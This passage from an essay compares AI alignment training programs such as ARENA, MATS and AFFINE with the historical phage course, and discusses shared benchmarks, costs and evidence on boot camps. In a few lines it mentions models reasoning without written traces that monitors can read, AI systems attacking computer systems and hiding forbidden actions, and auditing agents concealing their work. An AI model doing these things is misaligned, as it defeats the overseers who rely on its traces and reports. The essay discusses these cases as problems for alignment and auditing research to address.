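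Outsiders cannot study the strongest systems in this way. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. Access is uneven inside companies too, and some employees report having little more than academics do. After Goodfire published its work on neurons, the forum user testingthewaters regretted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that outsiders have "no idea" whether the techniques apply to companies' private designs, but expected at least some of them to transfer.

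Companies could narrow this gap without releasing their models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed their translation tool on Claude, then released the training code and finished versions for popular open-weight models. If a company also reported a method's scores on both a common set of open models and its private models, outsiders would learn how well results on the open models predict results on stronger systems, though they would still have to trust the company's figures.

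### A core method that changed

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that over the past year the team had shifted its focus to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behavior after it happens.

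Lindsey gives two practical reasons for looking inside models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may therefore miss more, so studying its internals becomes more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

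Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith, ARENA's founder Callum McDougall and five colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team can solve directly. Less than three weeks later, the team released Gemma Scope 2, although it had already given less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It said in the release that ARENA's exercises would switch to Gemma Scope 2, so newcomers would practice on up-to-date examples of a tool that the team was developing less.

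New methods also arrive quickly. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists the translation tool in May 2026 and, in July, the Jacobian lens, which shows what words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described in *Circuits Updates* an improved lens that could directly replace the July version, with a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model.

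At Cold Spring Harbor, researchers kept counting plaques after the T phages were no longer the main object of study. In interpretability, by contrast, some models have stayed in use longer than the methods. An alignment standard should therefore probably specify the models and the scoring but leave the method open, as the synthetic biology instructors did when they started everyone with the same loop of DNA. Researchers could then compare next year's techniques with this year's on the same terms.

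### Several partial standards

| Candidate | Same object | Cheap | Fast | Countable outcome | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and Pythia with common software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but groups use different scores | Doubtful for the smallest models |
| Gemma Scope | Yes, if groups choose the same version | Yes to use, no to make | Yes | Partly | Uncertain |
| Inspect | No | Depends on the model | Usually | Yes | Depends on the evaluation |
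| AuditBench | Yes, after checking the models | Partly | Fairly | Yes | Uncertain |

Alignment has several partial standards. Interpretability researchers share models and software by custom but score their results differently. People who run evaluations share software but often choose their own tests. Only AuditBench combines common models with a common score, and a full standard seems most likely to form around test sets like it.

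Alignment does not yet have a standard research setup. AuditBench is less than a year old, and researchers who reuse its models do not necessarily use its scoring. For example, the study that screened 13 of the models applied its own threshold. Szablewski and colleagues make a good case for developing a better set first, since standardizing too early could lead everyone to study flaws that are unusually easy to find.

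Even a successful standard for detecting flaws would cover only part of alignment. It would help little with Gabriel Weil's work on liability or with a proof about idealized agents.

### Shared problems for theorists

Theorists could agree on problems instead of models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does something like this for interpretability, but theorists would need more precise problem statements, because two people who understand a problem differently may prove unrelated theorems.

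For debate, a common statement would have to specify how many steps the judge can check, how much computing power the debaters have and whether they can see each other's arguments. These assumptions play the same role as the growth medium in a phage experiment. A theorem about a judge who can check 20 steps can't be compared directly with one about a judge who can check a thousand.

A precise problem would meet three of the five criteria. Everyone would work on the same object, sharing it would cost almost nothing, and other people could check the results, though by verifying proofs and counterexamples rather than by counting. Results might take years. Whether they applied to a real system would depend on how well the assumptions described it, and experimenters could help by testing those assumptions on open-weight models.

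The choice of problems would matter as much as their precision. According to Kuhn, an approach attracts followers by solving problems that outsiders already consider important. A list drawn up by one group would mostly reflect that group's approach, so it would be better to ask researchers who disagree, such as Wentworth and the AuditBench team, for problems whose solution they would all count as progress. Eliciting latent knowledge might qualify, if they could agree on an exact statement of it.

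## The five features side by side

Only the phage course had all five features. In the table, Les Houches represents lecture schools, and the phage course's entries cover its first four years.

| Program | Length | Cohort | Core method | Standard setup | Hands-on practice | Mentors in residence | Cohort bonds | What participants take home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage course, 1945–48 | 3 weeks | 6–15 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Techniques for studying the same phages as other laboratories |
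| Les Houches, 1951 | 8 weeks | About 25 | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | A grounding in modern physics, and contacts |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | 26–29 | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Working code and a one-week project |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | Up to 120 | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | A research project, usually with funding to continue it |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | 12–20 | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial | A project that links their own field to alignment |
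| Iliad Intensive | 3–4 weeks | 16 in the first run | Partial | Partial | At least partial | Partial | Partial | An overview of the mathematics, with worked problems |

Lack of time doesn't explain the gaps, because the phage course was as short as any program here and a MATS fellow has up to four times as long. The longer alignment programs share less because their organizers give the extra weeks to separate projects. In return, MATS fellows usually leave with research well on its way to publication, which few phage students did.

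All four alignment programs get "partial" for mentors, but for different reasons. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, but many of the mentors seem to work somewhere else. ARENA and the Iliad Intensive have established researchers in the same building, but they are busy with their own jobs. To improve, MATS would have to move people, while ARENA would only need an hour or so of a nearby researcher's time.

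The Iliad Intensive's ratings are closest to those of Les Houches. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague also teaches through lectures and discussions, along with workshops and panels. But it lasts four days, which leaves little time for the long conversations that Les Houches students remembered.

### From ARENA to MATS

No single program needs every feature if people attend several. Someone who took ARENA and then MATS would get a core method, hands-on practice and a cohort that stays in touch, but only part of a standard setup and limited contact with resident mentors.

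The core method also loses some of its value when participants move from one program to another, because it helps a group most when everyone knows it. If one MATS fellow in ten had taken ARENA, both fellows would have taken it in only about one pair in a hundred. Many of the others may have learned the same techniques elsewhere, but a mentor could not count on that.

MATS recommends bootcamps such as ARENA to applicants and suggests PIBBSS as a way to gain research experience, but it requires neither. The MATS and ARENA calendars also fit together poorly. MATS set its summer fellowship deadline for January 18, two weeks into ARENA 7.0, and its autumn deadline for June 7, two weeks into ARENA 8.0 (MATS, 2026). Both times, ARENA participants had to apply before they had studied evaluations or started a project. Anyone who waited until the end of ARENA 7.0 to apply could not start at MATS until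 September 28, almost eight months later. Moving one deadline by a month would fix this with little disruption.

Nobody seems to have published how many people complete both ARENA and MATS. ARENA's three runs between September 2025 and June 2026 had 82 participants. Even if all of them had joined MATS's summer 2026 cohort, 38 of its 120 fellows would not have taken ARENA. At MATS's usual acceptance rate of 4% to 7%, three to six of the 82 would be admitted. The real number is probably higher, because ARENA's participants are stronger than the average applicant.

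The second step has also become much harder. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

It is also unclear whether taking a course first improves an applicant's chances. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, from the unsigned website on MATS's selection, counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had done. Using this count to tell an applicant whom a stream had ranked from one whom no stream had would work 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But the count treats a weekend event much like a five-week course, so this result doesn't show that ARENA is useless to applicants. Because of a bug in the application form, people who ticked "research program" saw the follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa, so the answers about particular programs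 are unreliable. MATS could find out whether courses help by including one working question about them on its next form.

### Four other fellowships

Anthropic's fellows spend four months on an empirical project with a mentor from the company. Anthropic describes how it matches fellows to mentors but doesn't mention a common course, so that feature is unknown. Fellows share offices in Berkeley and London that mentors "will visit," so this is partial residence at best. They mainly use open-weight models and public interfaces, which outside groups can also use, but Anthropic doesn't mention an agreed set.

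OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship as a pilot, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows can work from desks in Berkeley or remotely. The announcement doesn't specify where the mentors will be or mention any common training. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Each has to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. A good benchmark could become part of a standard setup, but if every fellow made a new one, researchers would only have more benchmarks to choose from.

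LASR Labs has the most shared training of the four. Its 13-week program starts with a "week 0" in which everyone examines a handful of possible projects and learns to judge which are worth doing. This teaches judgment more than technique, so it would count as a partial core method. Each team of three or four then writes one paper. Teammates share a setup, but other teams need not use it. The supervisors come from organizations such as Google DeepMind and UK AISI, and LASR doesn't say how often they are in the office.

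At Pivotal, about 25 fellows spend nine weeks on separate projects. Each meets weekly with an outside mentor and gets regular help from a research manager, much as at MATS. Harvard FAS Career Services also lists workshops and Q&A sessions with experts, but no common method. Some fellows write technical papers and others write policy briefs, so a single research setup would suit only part of the cohort.

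None of the four fills the gaps in the table. Some people take two fellowships in a row, and Pivotal reports that some of its alumni went on to Anthropic's. The second fellowship gives them more mentoring, but they could finish both without learning a method that the rest of their cohort knows.

### A common opening week

Two offices host most of these programs. LISA in London houses ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal and several of Iliad's courses. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, has desks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows and runs its own five-month program, described in *Astra Fellowship*. Each office could hold one opening week for all its new fellows.

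ARENA's teachers could run it with exercises they already have. Fellows might spend two days examining a small model, two days building and scoring an evaluation, and one day judging project proposals, as LASR's participants do. Fellows should be paired with people from other fellowships, because they would otherwise have little reason to work together.

The cost depends on whether the week is extra or replaces a week of research. Ryan Kidd of MATS estimates that each additional fellow costs $40,800. If that covers twelve weeks, an extra week costs about $3,400 per fellow, or roughly $410,000 for a cohort of 120. Replacing a research week costs almost no money, but at Pivotal it would take up one of nine weeks, or 11% of the program. Replacing a week would be easier for LASR, which already sets one aside, and for MATS's megastream, which begins with a trial week.

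Dates are a practical obstacle. In summer 2026, Pivotal's fellows started at LISA on June 29 and LASR's on July 20, so to start together, one program would have had to shift its dates by three weeks.

No one seems to have tried this across fellowships. Iliad came closest by letting its autumn fellows drop in on its taught course. MATS once ran its own common course but ended it, partly because of feedback from fellows.

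As that history suggests, the main objection is that many fellows would spend a week on things they already know or will never need. A legal scholar, for example, has little need to study how a small model works internally. Organizers could make the week optional for people working on law or pure theory and let others skip it by passing a short test. ARENA already lets people skip its first week, and six of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 did. But if the most experienced fellows all skip the week, newcomers lose their best partners, so organizers could ask a few of the experienced fellows to come as assistants.

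### Shared models for first projects

ARENA's last week is the best place to try a standard setup. Participants currently choose their own projects, but organizers could give every pair the same dozen models with planted flaws and the same scoring rules, and let each pair choose its method. The synthetic biology course at Cold Spring Harbor did much the same with its glowing bacteria.

With 15 pairs and 12 models, one run of ARENA would produce 180 results, and the next run could add to them. Some pairs should use the same method. If one of these pairs finds nine flaws and another finds five, the difference comes from how they carried out the method, or from luck. Researchers rarely measure this difference, but they need to know its size before they can say one method is better than another.

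This exercise suits a fellowship such as MATS less well than a course such as ARENA. Most MATS fellows continue their projects in the funded extension, so a fellow's first project is often also the main one. ARENA's participants risk less, since only two of the 29 people in ARENA 7.0 named an impressive final project as one of the most valuable things they gained.

The ARENA team would have to work with a group that builds such models, such as the LASR researchers who compared ways of planting flaws. Computing would cost little if the models were small. MATS's autumn fellows had $8,000 a month for computing, and Anthropic's have about $15,000. Paying someone to check the models, keep the scoring code working and replace old models would cost more. ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026 because its exercises go out of date quickly, and that person could do part of this work.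 No training program appears to have proposed a shared set for first projects.

The main objection comes from the organizers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory that first ran in the Czech Republic in spring 2026. They argue that the field cannot yet state its central problems properly. Funders and employers still want visible results within months, and newcomers can reliably produce those only by accepting someone else's framing of the problem too early. The organizers add that AI systems are becoming very good at well-specified problems, so people should learn to find the right question, which is what AI does worst.

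The second part of this argument is stronger. An AI agent may soon be able to run the entire exercise overnight, if it cannot already. Participants would then learn mostly from explaining why two methods disagreed, and organizers should leave time for that. The first part seems unlikely, because one week on planted flaws is probably too little to determine someone's view of alignment for years. It could happen if employers began to treat the scores as a qualification, so ARENA should publish results by method, without people's names.

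### Mentors on site for a fixed period

AFFINE also comes closest to having mentors in residence. Thirty participants lived together in a country house for a month, and the organizers list 19 mentors, some of whom stayed the whole month and others only part of it. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) gives a budget of $179,520 for about 35 people, or roughly $5,100 each.

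The results are less favorable to resident mentors than one might expect. Participants could use an app to mark topics they were willing to explain, and AFFINE reports that they gained most of their expertise from one another. The organizers want to assign each participant a mentor next time, so living in the same house as mentors apparently wasn't enough for everyone to get guidance.

Johannes Mayer, who later became a mentor, had criticized the plan beforehand. In his experience, newcomers avoid the hard part of alignment by turning to an easier problem or reading more. He doubted that intensive study would teach them to keep going when there is no obvious next step. A resident mentor could at least notice this avoidance within a day, whereas a mentor who calls once a week might mistake it for a productive week of reading.

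At MATS, mentors could come for the first two weeks, when fellows are choosing projects and bad choices are still easy to reverse. But if all 100 mentors did this, it would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years of one researcher's work. A rota that kept two mentors on site throughout a twelve-week program would be more realistic, at 24 weeks in total. Housing and feeding them would cost about $30,000 at AFFINE's rate, and probably more in Berkeley. MATS would have to organize the rota, and the mentors' employers would have to agree to it.

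ARENA could do something similar without housing anyone. If two researchers at LISA each kept an hour free every working day for five weeks, that would take 50 hours in total.

The main objection is that mentors would lose time for their own research, especially company researchers who cannot take their models with them. AFFINE raises another, that close supervision can make newcomers less independent. Both are reasons to keep the period short. Mentors who can bring their work should, so that fellows see them struggle with unsolved problems, as Delbrück's students saw him do.

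### Alumni as instructors and a yearly meeting

Former participants already return to help at several programs. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic as a researcher and has since mentored several groups of fellows, according to MATS. Anthropic now also lists her as a possible mentor for its own program. At ARENA, alumni give talks and career advice.

Few of them seem to return to teach the course itself, as Mark Adams did a year after he took the phage course. ARENA could invite two alumni from each run to teach in the next one. They would remember which exercises had confused them and could tell the new cohort which techniques they had used since. Paying two people for five weeks at the $5,000 a month that MATS paid its autumn fellows would cost about $11,500. Alumni with jobs would also need leave from their employers, which may be harder to get than the money.

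People usually worry that such an arrangement makes a field more closed, because alumni teach what they were taught. ARENA could reduce this risk by choosing one of the two from people who had gone into another line of research. In a related case, AFFINE's organizers first thought they had made a mistake by admitting people who wanted to work on policy, but those participants told them the seminar had been more useful than events about policy.

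Alignment researchers already have conferences that can serve as the yearly meeting. *London Alignment Workshop* describes a two-day event in March 2026, the latest in a series held in cities around the world. Iliad planned a five-day conference in Berkeley that August for more than 100 people, who could propose and lead their own sessions. It also scheduled a three-week Intensive at the same venue, starting the Monday after the conference ended, so newcomers could meet researchers and then stay for the course. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had a similar arrangement, and its *Annual Report 1965* (1965) lists both courses and a phage conference.

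Iliad or the workshop's organizers could set aside one day for people to bring results on the shared models and rerun one another's experiments. This would require little beyond computing and a day taken from other sessions. It would be a poor use of a rare meeting if everyone arrived with different models and different scores, so the organizers should wait until at least two groups have used the shared set.

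A meeting like this can also keep former students in touch for decades. When a writer for LabLit visited Cold Spring Harbor, the bacterial genetics symposium that people still called "The Phage Meeting" was ending its 59th year. Graduate students at their first meeting were having drinks with white-haired colleagues of Delbrück's.

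## Whether the historical record justifies copying the courses

Molecular biology flourished, and many of its leading researchers had once spent a few summer weeks at Cold Spring Harbor. It is tempting to conclude that alignment should have a course like theirs. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The courses helped to cause the success of their fields.
2. Short, intensive training has lasting effects on researchers.
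3. Alignment resembles phage biology in the ways that made the phage course useful.
4. The skills people learn by doing experiments themselves will still be worth having.

### What else helped phage research

In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's report for 1968, James Watson wrote that many of the day's most distinguished investigators had taken the summer courses before making their famous discoveries. He believed they often "learned what was important to do" there and went home to do it. But he added that the laboratory had to choose "bright students," who might have made discoveries anyway.

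People also remember the phage course because phage research flourished. Suppose 20 new fields had a summer course and five flourished, while 40 had no course and ten flourished. The success rate is 25% in both groups, but someone who looked only at famous fields would find five impressive courses. The real numbers are unknown. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, most research groups that try to establish a new approach fail, and few people write histories of those that do.

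Max Delbrück came close to running the missing comparison. Starting in 1965, he organized eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor on the fungus Phycomyces, according to the National Academies Press. Each lasted about two months, and more than 100 people attended in all. The workshops had the same leader and site as the early phage courses, focused on a single organism and lasted much longer, but Phycomyces never became the basis of a new discipline. Good arrangements were evidently not enough, though the way an organism senses light may have been a harder problem than heredity.

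Phage research had other advantages. Milislav Demerec, the laboratory's director from 1941 to 1960, switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages and helped others do the same, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?*, which speculated about the physical nature of the gene, probably attracted many of the physicists. Other recruits, such as Ole Maaløe from Copenhagen and Jean Weigle from Geneva, trained under Delbrück at Caltech.

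Money for virus research was also available to people studying phages, which are viruses. Creager (2010), in *The paradox of the phage group*, points out that two charities, the American Cancer Society and the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (which ran the March of Dimes), gave virus research substantial support before the federal government spent much on basic biomedical science. Emory Ellis was studying phages to learn how viruses might cause cancer when he showed Delbrück his first plaques. Watson later lost a fellowship by moving to Cambridge, where he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. The National Foundation gave him another on Delbrück's strong recommendation.

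Copying the phage course without the grants might leave out the more important part. MATS's funded extensions, which have no counterpart in the phage course itself, may help its fellows more than a core method like the phage course's would.

### Who wrote the history

Much of the familiar story comes from the people who succeeded. *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (Cairns, Stent and Watson, 1966) gathers recollections for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, mostly by biologists whose careers he had influenced. Two of its three editors, Stent and Watson, had belonged to his circle since the 1940s.

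The historian Pnina Abir-Am calls the birthday volume a "winner take all" collection that presented American phage research as if it had started from scratch. Abir-Am (2022), in *Neeraja Sankaran, A Tale of Two Viruses*, describes earlier researchers who were forgotten because of the group's fame. Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman of the Pasteur Institute, for example, had concluded correctly that phages show genetic continuity. The Nazis deported them to Auschwitz, where they died. Nicholas Mullins drew on the volume in his study of the phage group's growth, so his account is not fully independent of it.

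William Summers, a molecular biologist and historian, published a broader history in 2023. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun 2024) reports Summers's view that the group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their plans for molecular biology. This explanation is less flattering than the convenience of the T phages. But Summers also presents the group as a model of how disciplines form. He emphasizes its quantitative thinking and the fact that phages were the right tool at the right time. A new program could teach the quantitative thinking but could not arrange the timing.

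Historians still debate whether molecular biology emerged in the 1930s or after World War II, according to *Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective*. If the earlier date is right, the phage course cannot have started the field. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* names the phage group and a Medical Research Council unit in Britain among a few centers around which researchers organized after 1945.

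Defenders of the course can reply that it demonstrably spread particular techniques through people such as Mark Adams, as the cloning course later did through Gert-Jan van Ommen. Maloy goes further and compares the courses' effect to a scientific revolution in Kuhn's sense, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

The record therefore supports using a course to spread a technique that already works, but it gives much less reason to expect that a course will turn alignment into a mature field.

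### A null result for boot camps

Historical cases can't provide a control group, but education researchers have tried to study short courses with one. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American institutions for two years. Forty-eight of them had attended a boot camp or summer bridge program just before or after their first year. Boot camps typically last two days to two weeks, and bridge programs four to eight weeks.

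The researchers examined the students' written work as well as their opinions. Each student submitted a research proposal or report before starting the doctorate and after each of the first two years. Two biologists with doctorates scored every sample without knowing who had written it, on skills such as framing a testable hypothesis and choosing controls. The researchers also checked the students' publications and surveyed them about their confidence, their advisers and their sense of belonging.

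Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a program and students who had not. They made each comparison twice, adjusting for different background characteristics each time. The first set had two statistically significant differences and the second had four, all favoring students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six in each set, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

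One possible reason is that people learn better when they spread practice out. Feldon and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who took a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners tend to mistake intensity for effectiveness, which could explain why boot camps get good reviews.

This is a warning for ARENA, whose participants rate it highly on the last day. ARENA could compare them with participants in TARA, which spreads much of the same material over 14 Saturdays, by giving both groups the same test before the course and six months after it.

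### Why the result may not apply

Karen Word helps run Software and Data Carpentry, which teach short courses in programming and data analysis. In *When Do Workshops Work?* (2017), Word objects that the study pooled programs with different aims. If ten of the 48 students attended a camp that improved their writing by half a standard deviation, and the other camps did nothing for writing, the average gain would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

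The study could easily have missed a gain that small. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 48 people with 246 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, which would move an average student to the 67th percentile. A smaller benefit could still be worth a week of someone's time.

Word's other main objection is that doctoral students go on to years of training that may cover the same skills, so those who skipped the boot camp could catch up. Most students on the phage course had no such alternative, because few people outside Delbrück's circle knew the techniques. Word accepts that a longer course is better where one is available, but says short courses often exist because instructors are scarce.

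Alignment is somewhere in between. A university student can increasingly learn how a transformer works from an ordinary course, but would have more trouble finding one on AI control. ARENA's advantage in its older topics is therefore likely to shrink, as Les Houches lost its advantage in basic quantum mechanics.

The camps also taught broader material than the phage course. Their most common subjects were data analysis, programming, experimental design and academic writing, while the phage course spent three weeks on one family of experiments. The measures that Feldon and colleagues describe also include no direct test of programming, which is most of what ARENA teaches. Their result is good evidence against expecting a few weeks of general research training to transform a doctorate, but weaker evidence against teaching one technique to people who will use it the following month.

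Word's evidence that short courses work has the opposite weakness. In a follow-up survey with 530 responses, 77% said they were more confident using the tools they had learned, and 54% said they had made their analyses more reproducible. Nobody checked the analyses, and people who found a workshop useful may have been more likely to respond.

### Studies that find benefits

Studies of narrower training tend to be more favorable. Surgical boot camps may be the closest to a bench course, because trainees practice specific procedures by hand. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of such courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that they help in the short term (less than six months) but that their lasting effects are uncertain. A short-term benefit might be enough for an alignment fellow who starts a project the week after a course.

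Other studies compare participants with their own earlier scores. In *Building capacity for HIV and implementation science among students*, average scores for knowledge of implementation science (the study of how to put proven treatments into practice) rose from 2.56 to 4.13 after a six-week boot camp. Leadership scores also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. This design can show that people learned something, but not that they learned more than they would have elsewhere. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* reports gains from a data science program, but also says that such programs have multiplied without robust studies of whether they work.

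Satisfaction is the weakest measure. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp*, 96% of respondents said the program had improved their research proposals at least moderately. They may be right, but such answers are a poor guide to skill, which is why Feldon and colleagues wrote their paper.

*How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* compared a two-year program with an accelerated one-year version. The two-year students had better ratings of their research skills and more publications, though they also had twice as long to publish. They were no more likely to enroll in graduate school or to feel that they belonged in science. The publication result fits MATS's practice of extending fellowships so that people can finish their papers.

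*Productivity, impact, and collaboration differences between transdisciplinary and traditionally trained doctoral students* found that students trained across disciplines published as much as others, and that their papers had more impact and involved more collaboration between fields. This result is mildly encouraging for PIBBSS, but the group was small and trained for years, while PIBBSS fellows have about three months.

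### Applicants who just missed a place

The best evidence about alignment programs would come from comparing participants with applicants who nearly got in. ARENA has made such a comparison, but no program seems to have published one.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff in MATS's summer 2026 formula would be a weak test of the program's effect, even though the two groups should have been similar. The streams turned down most of the people who passed, so the comparison would mostly be between rejected applicants.

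A lottery would work better. ARENA could admit its 20 strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 20 for the last ten places. After three runs, it could compare 30 lottery winners with 30 losers. If 18 of the winners and nine of the losers were working in alignment a year later, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about 4% of the time. A result of 15 to 12 would be nearly useless, since chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 60% of the time.

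Some applicants who lost the lottery would go to other programs, so it would compare ARENA with whatever people do instead, which is the comparison a funder needs. The lottery would do little harm to selection, because the organizers can hardly be confident about who deserves the thirtieth place and who the thirty-first. It still wouldn't measure ARENA's effect on the 20 strongest applicants, who might have done well anywhere.

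### Slower answers and private knowledge

Phage students usually had an answer by the next day about the virus they wanted to understand. A student who made a dilution error could find it and try again within the three-week course. An alignment student can run a flawless experiment on a small model and still not learn whether the result holds for the future systems that worry alignment researchers. Students can use such experiments to correct their technique, but not their judgment of what is worth studying. They therefore depend more on criticism from experienced researchers, as the theorists at Les Houches did.

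Organizers could make up for some of this by having participants practice prediction. A pair might test a method on a model from 2024, write down how well they expect it to work on one from 2026, and run the second test the next morning. They would quickly see how far off their predictions were. It is better to make these mistakes first on existing models, although the gap between two of those may be much smaller than the gap between current models and the future ones that matter.

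Unlike phage training, alignment training can also serve general AI development. People who have built a transformer and trained a model with reinforcement learning have skills that companies need to make their systems more capable. A phage student who lost interest and went into medicine did not harm phage research, but an ARENA graduate who speeds up AI development might worsen the problem the course exists to solve. MATS's 75% figure leaves a quarter of its alumni unaccounted for, and some of them may be doing such work.

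The effect is probably small, since companies can train engineers themselves and ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time. Programs could still report how many alumni work mainly on making models more capable. If the number is large, the programs could teach less general engineering and more evaluations and control, although the latter skills are useful to developers too.

The phage and cloning courses also taught the best methods available, from people who had helped develop them. A researcher from an AI company who speaks at ARENA may have to leave out the most useful details, and outsiders cannot study the strongest models closely. A fellowship inside a company could give fellows both the details and the access, but confidentiality rules might then prevent them from sharing what they learned as freely as van Ommen did.

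These differences weaken the case for copying the entire phage course. They matter least for work on open-weight models, where newcomers can still get quick answers and share everything they learn.

### Which skills AI leaves to people

AI agents already carry out some alignment experiments, including the 11,648 investigations in AuditBench's full comparison. If each took a person an hour, 30 ARENA participants working six hours a day would need about 13 weeks to do them all. A program that mainly supplies people to run experiments is therefore less valuable than it would have been in 1945, when six more people made a real difference to phage research.

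Delbrück's admission test covered exponential functions and the multiplication of large numbers. Pocket calculators later made it unnecessary to multiply by hand, but exponential functions remained useful, because a student who understands dilution and random infection can tell when a calculated yield is absurd. ARENA's organizers now have to decide which of their exercises teach skills that tools have similarly made unnecessary.

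Some people would drop most of the coding. They argue that an agent can write the experiment, and that a newcomer's time is better spent choosing a question, predicting the result and deciding what would count against that prediction. AFFINE's organizers take a similar position. Feldon and colleagues cite research that offers some support, which found that graduate students' experimental design and data analysis did not improve much until they could use the literature and form testable hypotheses. Earlier courses could not easily start with those skills, because students still had to learn lab techniques such as pipetting before they could test a hypothesis.

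The opposing argument is that people cannot check work they have never done. Someone who has extracted a model's internal values by hand is more likely to notice when they look odd because of a silent bug, like the one from Hugging Face's update. Alignment researchers also have a reason for caution that phage researchers lacked, because an agent investigating a model may share the model's flaw or conceal what it has done. A field that relied on such agents would need people who could repeat at least part of an experiment without them.

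Both answers are plausible, and ARENA could compare them in a single run. Half the participants would write the code for the interpretability exercises themselves, and the other half would direct an AI agent to write it. Everyone would then review 20 AI-written experiments on their own, ten of which would contain a planted error. The organizers would count the errors each person caught and the sound experiments they wrongly rejected. If those who wrote the code themselves did no better, ARENA could give that time to projects instead.
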